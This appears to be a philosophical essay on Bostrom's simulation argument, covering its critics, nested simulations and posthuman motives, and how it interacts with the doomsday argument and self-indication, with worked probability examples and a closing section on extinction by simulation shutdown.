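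Edge and Brown (2026) answered Vazza in a commentary in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. In their blog post about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they say he asserts the escalation without arguing for it. They say that observers' results have to agree when compared, but that this doesn't require computing the unobserved interior of the Earth. They are right that Vazza hasn't shown otherwise. They are less convincing when they suggest that experience takes little computation to simulate because people process only about 10 bits per second. Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed is based on simulating neurons, which have to fire however little information gets through.

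Vazza (2026) stood by his result in a Mastodon post that April, saying that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. That is a reasonable description of the paper, but the claim in its title, that it is "(nearly) impossible that we live in a simulation", is much bigger. Nobody has yet worked out how much computation it would take to keep a few billion observant people, some of them physicists, from noticing anything odd. Bostrom's view that it would be small compared with the computation needed to simulate their brains is plausible but still a guess.

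### Simulations inside simulations

If simulated people can become posthuman, they can build computers and run simulations of their own. The computer at the bottom then has to do the computing for every level above it. In *Simulation Inferences*, Gwern points out that this lets us put a lower bound on the computing power of any universe simulating ours.

An ancestor-simulation takes at most 1.5 × 10^37 operations on the corrected figures. Computers are the hardest thing for simulators to fake. If the people in the simulation build one planet-sized computer of the kind Bostrom describes, running that machine for a single second takes 10^42 operations, about 67,000 times as many as simulating all of their history up to then.

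In 2003 Bostrom granted that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much computing power. His FAQ adds that simulators could limit the computing power available to the people inside, or end the simulation when it starts to need too much. Most civilizations would then be "leaf nodes", simulated civilizations that never run simulations of their own. This doesn't weaken the trilemma, because a single layer of simulations is enough for simulated people to outnumber unsimulated ones.

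### Would posthumans want to?

With this much computing power, the second proposition, that almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations, requires the fraction that run them to be extremely small. Suppose a tenth of civilizations become posthuman, and only one in a billion of those is interested in running the simulations. If each interested civilization uses one planet-sized computer for one year to simulate two trillion histories, there are still 200 simulated histories for every real one, so more than 99% of people like us are simulated.

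Bostrom considers two things that might keep the number of exceptions low enough. One is that posthumans might all decide it is wrong to create people who will suffer as much as our ancestors did. He isn't sure they would, since most of us think it good that the human race exists. Agreement would not be enough either, because a civilization would also have to stop the people who disagreed. He told The New York Times in 2007 that "the fact that something is immoral doesn't mean it won't happen".

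Enforcement looks hard if the hardware resembles what he describes. He cites engineer Eric Drexler's design for a processor the size of a sugar cube that performs 10^21 instructions per second. A billion of these would fit in a cube ten meters on each side, not counting cooling and power. If each instruction counts as one operation, they could simulate a complete human history in about six months, even at the highest estimate of the brain's computing power. The authorities would have to find every such cube in a civilization that might span many star systems, and nearly every civilization would have to succeed at this.

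The other possibility is that posthumans lose interest in simulating their ancestors. They may have better ways of studying the past, and if they want fun they could stimulate their pleasure centers directly. This is easier to believe than a ban, because nobody has to enforce it. But it has to be true of nearly every individual with enough resources, in nearly every civilization. Human desires vary so much that one would expect a few people in any large population to want almost anything. Some people want to eat soil, for example. Even a few posthumans who wanted to run simulations could be enough to run many of them. Posthumans might vary less, particularly if they can choose their own desires or those of their descendants.

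Chalmers adds a third route: simulators might avoid making their simulated people conscious. They could then keep whatever scientific or entertainment value simulations have without causing any suffering, so they would give up less than if they stopped running simulations altogether. But this may not be possible. Bostrom doesn't think it's obvious that something could behave just like a human without having experiences. If he is right about substrate-independence, copying a brain closely enough to predict what it will do might also be enough to make the copy conscious.

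## How the trilemma relates to the doomsday argument and to extinction

In his FAQ, Poundstone counts the simulation question among "perhaps the most significant applications" of doomsday reasoning. In both the doomsday argument and the simulation argument, you consider your place among a large group of observers and reach a surprising conclusion, either that humanity will end sooner than you thought or that you are more likely to be simulated than you thought.

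Bostrom denies that the simulation argument and the doomsday argument rest on the same premise. The simulation argument uses bland indifference, which applies only when you don't know which group you are in, as when a patient in a drug trial doesn't know whether they are getting the drug or the placebo. Suppose instead that you know you are patient number 7 in the trial but not how many patients it will enroll. To infer from your low number that the trial is probably small, you have to reason as if you could equally well have been any of the patients, including people who haven't enrolled yet. The doomsday argument needs this stronger premise, because you have to treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live even though you know that you live in the twenty-first century.

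The two arguments also use their premises differently. The simulation argument uses bland indifference to work out which person you probably are in a world whose makeup you already know, while the doomsday argument uses your place in the order of human births to revise your view of which world you live in. So you can accept the simulation argument and reject the doomsday argument, as Bostrom does, and Poundstone's description of one as an application of the other is a little misleading.

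Carlsmith's repair to the simulation argument blurs this distinction, because he also sets aside what you know and asks what you would have expected beforehand. But his main example compares ten versions of one world, all with the same number of people, so it gives you no reason to expect a small population rather than a large one.

### Lewis and Richmond

Philosophers disagree about whether the simulation argument or the doomsday argument is better. Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, accepts that the two have similar structures but concludes that their differences make the simulation argument succeed and the doomsday argument fail. Alasdair Richmond, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, ranks them the other way in *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments*.

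Richmond's earlier paper, *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and simulated worlds* (2008), starts from Timothy Chambers's parody of the doomsday argument. Chambers argued that if a short future makes our place in history less unusual, a short past does too, so we should become more confident that humanity began recently, as Bishop Ussher believed when he dated the Creation to 4004 BC. Richmond replies that we have fossils and radiocarbon dates for the past but no "census-returns from the future". Doomsday reasoning only multiplies the odds you start with, and the odds of a recent Creation start so low that they can stay low after the increase.

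Poundstone thinks the parody can still pose a problem for Bostrom's argument, and he adds a parody of his own. In 1714 Tobias Swinden argued that hell is inside the Sun, which has room for 100 billion damned souls. If six billion people are alive on Earth and you treat yourself as a random soul, the probability that you are already in hell is 100/106, or about 94%. But if this is hell, much of what you believe about the world is false, so you have no reason to trust the population figures you started with.

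Someone could make the same complaint about simulations. If we are simulated, the physics behind Bostrom's estimates of future computing power may be simulated too. Bostrom answers that if we are simulated, the simulation hypothesis is true, and if we aren't, we can trust our evidence about computers and the argument works as before. This is a good defense of the trilemma. Swinden has no equivalent, because he had no good evidence for a solar hell even if we are alive on Earth. Bostrom's answer is less helpful for calculating a precise probability of being simulated, because we know much less about how many simulations a computer in some other universe could run.

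Lewis's ranking seems better supported, because the simulation argument relies on the weaker premise. Richmond doesn't really champion the doomsday argument either. He told Richard Marshall in the interview *Is time travel possible?* that someone who accepts this general style of reasoning need not "follow either argument terribly far". He also finds it hard to make sense of the "random" draw, since nobody shuffled birth ranks the way an organizer shuffles raffle tickets.

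### What the first proposition says about extinction

If almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman, we probably won't either, unless we have reason to think we are special. Bostrom sees no such reason. He allows that strong evidence about our own case could override the average. For example, if we found a giant meteor heading for Earth, we should think our chances are worse than a typical civilization's.

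None of this implies a date for human extinction. Humanity could stay near its present level of technology for a very long time, or civilization could collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. In both cases, we would go extinct before becoming posthuman only in the sense that every species eventually dies out. Bostrom thinks it more natural to expect that some powerful technology, such as self-replicating nanobots that feed on organic matter, will kill us. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) also describes ways in which progress could stop for good while people survive. For example, they might run out of easily mined resources, or a stable world government might suppress new technology. Bostrom thinks such outcomes are much less likely than sudden extinction.

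Evidence for the first proposition therefore comes mainly from studying the hazards. If we learned that nearly every advanced civilization runs into some danger it can't avoid, we should become more confident in it. If we came close to technological maturity and saw no such danger ahead, we should become less confident in it and more confident in the other two propositions.

The absence of visible aliens is harder to interpret. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that colonizes space must be extremely improbable, and if that step is ahead of us, the first proposition is probably true. But it could be behind us, for instance at the origin of life or of complex cells. In that case very few planets produce a civilization like ours, but most of those civilizations might become posthuman. Bostrom therefore thinks that finding independently evolved life on another planet, especially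 multicellular life, would be bad news, because it would make it more likely that the improbable step is ahead of us.

### The three-in-four figure

On page 273 of *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone writes that Bostrom puts the probability of long-term survival at "three in four" and rejects a doomsday shift. In his 2002 paper, however, Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate "may be considerably higher". Three in four is therefore the highest probability of avoiding disaster that he thought reasonable, and his own estimate could have been much lower.

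An existential disaster also need not kill everyone. Bostrom's definition includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so a permanent global dictatorship could count. The probability that humanity survives could therefore be above three in four. If Poundstone took the figure from this paper, he turned a limit on the probability of existential disaster into an estimate of the probability of survival. He may instead have used a later figure from Bostrom.

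In *The end is nigh*, an article for Times Higher Education, Leslie (1996) says he was first inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, but raised it to 40% after considering the dangers in light of the doomsday argument. That multiplies the odds by about 13.

The shift can be far larger. Take 75% as the prior probability of long-term survival. Suppose that 200 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out early, and 200 trillion if it doesn't. On self-sampling, your probability of having any particular birth rank among the first 200 billion is 1 in 200 billion if the end is early and 1 in 200 trillion if it is late. Your rank is a thousand times more likely if the end is early, so the odds become:

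early : late = 0.25 × 1,000 : 0.75 × 1 = 250 : 0.75

The probability of long-term survival falls from 75% to 0.75/250.75, or about 0.3%. If the late total were only 13 times the early one, it would fall to about 19%. The doomsday argument lowers the probability of survival further when you expect a successful future to contain more people.

### Why Bostrom refuses the shift

Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument may be sound in theory but that some of the conditions for applying it don't hold in our case. The difficulty is the reference class. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* explains that whether self-sampling leads to doomsday can depend on which observers you include. Including everyone who will ever live gives the thousandfold shift. But if you include only the first 200 billion people, the class is the same size whether humanity ends early or late, so your birth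 rank is equally likely either way and the probability of survival stays at 75%.

A narrower class isn't obviously illegitimate. People a million years from now will know that they don't live near the start of history, so it is unclear why you should reason as if you might have been one of them. But you can't narrow the class without limit. If it includes only people with exactly your experiences, any theory on which at least one such person exists predicts those experiences equally well. Bostrom points out that in a big enough universe every possible human observation is made by somebody, including the misleading ones, so scientists need some way to say which observations are typical.

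Bostrom therefore needs a reference class wide enough for ordinary science but narrow enough to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion. In 2002 he admitted that a solution to the problem of choosing one "doesn't yet exist". That is a good reason not to treat the argument's shift towards early extinction as compulsory, but it doesn't prove the shift wrong.

### The self-indication assumption

Other critics keep the wide class and cancel the shift with the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Before considering your birth rank, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people it contains. In the example, this favors the late end by a factor of 1,000 and raises the probability of survival from 75% to 99.97%. Your birth rank then favors the early end by the same factor, which returns the probability to 75%.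 The two steps cancel exactly for any population sizes, because you multiply by the population in the first and divide by it in the second.

The multiplication is plainly right in one case. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes an infinite cosmos in which every civilization tosses a fair coin once its population reaches 200 billion. On heads it is destroyed, and on tails it lasts until 200 trillion people have lived. If you don't know your birth rank, you should think it a thousand times more likely that your civilization's coin lands tails than heads, because tails civilizations contain a thousand times as many people. When you learn that you are among the first 200 billion, you return to even odds, as expected for a fair coin.

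In that cosmos, short-lived and long-lived civilizations both exist, so you are only counting people who exist. The self-indication assumption extends the same weighting to people who may not exist. The trilemma needs this extension because its first proposition is about the fate of nearly *all* civilizations. If they all die early or all last, and you don't know which, there is no mix of short-lived and long-lived civilizations to count, and self-sampling produces the thousandfold shift again.

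Bostrom rejects the extension because of a story about a "presumptuous philosopher", which Richmond retells with the same populations. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one with 200 billion observers and the other with 200 trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a thousand times more likely. Most people find the philosopher's argument absurd.

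Bradley Monton defends self-indication by arguing that self-sampling has equally strange results. Suppose you know only that you were alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute in April 2002. If exactly one person fits that description, a random human is a thousand times more likely to be that person when the total population is 200 billion than when it is 200 trillion. This produces a doomsday shift without mentioning birth rank. Richmond agrees with another philosopher, Darren Bradley, that the example implicitly relies on birth rank. It works only if you assume that the person exists even in the smaller population, which already tells you roughly how early you were born.

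*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that favoring larger populations doesn't cancel the doomsday argument once you allow for the different ways observers could be spread through the universe. A universe can indeed have a huge population because it contains many civilizations, even if none lasts long. But the coin example also contains many civilizations, and the cancellation still works there. The presumptuous philosopher thought experiment is a bigger problem for self-indication.

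### Combining the two arguments

Suppose you divide your credence evenly between the three propositions, as Bostrom suggested in 2003. Suppose also that there will be 200 billion people in total if the first proposition is true and 200 trillion if either of the others is. The doomsday shift then changes the odds from 1 : 1 : 1 to 1,000 : 1 : 1. The probability of extinction rises to about 99.8%, and the probability of the simulation hypothesis falls to about 0.1%.

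This is too simple, partly because failing to become posthuman doesn't determine how many people will ever be born. At today's 130 million births a year, a species that stayed at our level would reach 200 trillion births in about 1.5 million years. Posthumans might also fall outside the reference class. Poundstone writes of "a singularity, a boundary of the reference class" in the distance, which need not mean that everybody dies. If posthumans don't count, our low birth rank fits an early transition to posthumanity as well as it fits early extinction.

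The calculation also assumes that our apparent birth rank is our real one. A simulated person who counts back 100 billion births is counting births in a simulated history, and people in other simulations will get the same answer. Suppose there are a million simulated histories that each stop after 200 billion births, and one real history that continues to 200 trillion. About one person in 200 billion then appears to have your birth rank, almost the same fraction as if humanity had really ended after 200 billion births. Your rank then counts only against the second proposition, that almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations, and no longer favors extinction over simulation.

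If you add the self-indication assumption, the answer changes again. A million and one people now appear to have your birth rank if the simulation hypothesis is true, but only one does if either of the other propositions is. The table shows the results, always starting from an even split:

| Method | Almost no civilizations become posthuman | Almost no posthumans run simulations | We are simulated |
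|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Doomsday shift, birth rank taken at face value | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Doomsday shift, simulated people included | 50% | 0.05% | 49.95% |
| Simulated people included, plus self-indication | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 99.9998% |

The same starting probabilities can therefore imply either near-certain extinction or near-certain simulation. Bostrom can keep his even split only by rejecting both the doomsday shift and self-indication. Someone who uses self-indication to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion must also accept its effect on the simulation hypothesis.

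The third row depends on the simulations being short. If each simulated history continued to 200 trillion births, your birth rank would be as strong evidence against the simulation hypothesis as it is against a long real future. So someone who accepts doomsday reasoning and thinks we are simulated should expect our simulation to end early.

### Extinction by shutdown

In 2002, Bostrom listed ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put the shutdown of our simulation third, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and after nuclear war, but ahead of badly programmed superintelligence. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave shutdown out while nobody had refuted the simulation argument. The simulators might stop the simulation because of something we do or for reasons unrelated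 to us.

Simulators might end a simulation because it needs too much computing power. Bostrom writes that if this is true of simulating a posthuman civilization, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. We could then avoid nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other danger in our own world, and still die because we had advanced that far. This could happen even if most unsimulated civilizations became posthuman, because they don't depend on anyone else's computers. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom adds that simulators could end such a simulation without ending the lives of the people in it.

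Simulators might also end our simulation if we found out we were in one. The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that experiments to test whether we are simulated could be dangerous for this reason. If the simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilizations develop, an experiment that revealed the truth to us would make our history diverge from the histories they want to study, and they might no longer think the simulation worth running. Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run a test that could give a clear answer. He also doubts that we could design one, since simulators could fake the results.

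The danger of discovering that we live in a simulation depends on what the simulators want. If they run simulations for entertainment, they might enjoy watching us find out. Philosophical arguments should be safe in any case. People in unsimulated civilizations can think of them too and will reach the same conclusions, so reading Bostrom's paper doesn't make our history any less realistic.

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that we may hope we are simulated, because this would make the first proposition less likely. He added that if simulators tend to end their simulations before the posthuman stage, our best hope is that almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations. If the three propositions are equally likely, our chance of becoming posthuman is at most about two in three if simulators always let simulated people reach that stage, and at most about one in three if they never do.
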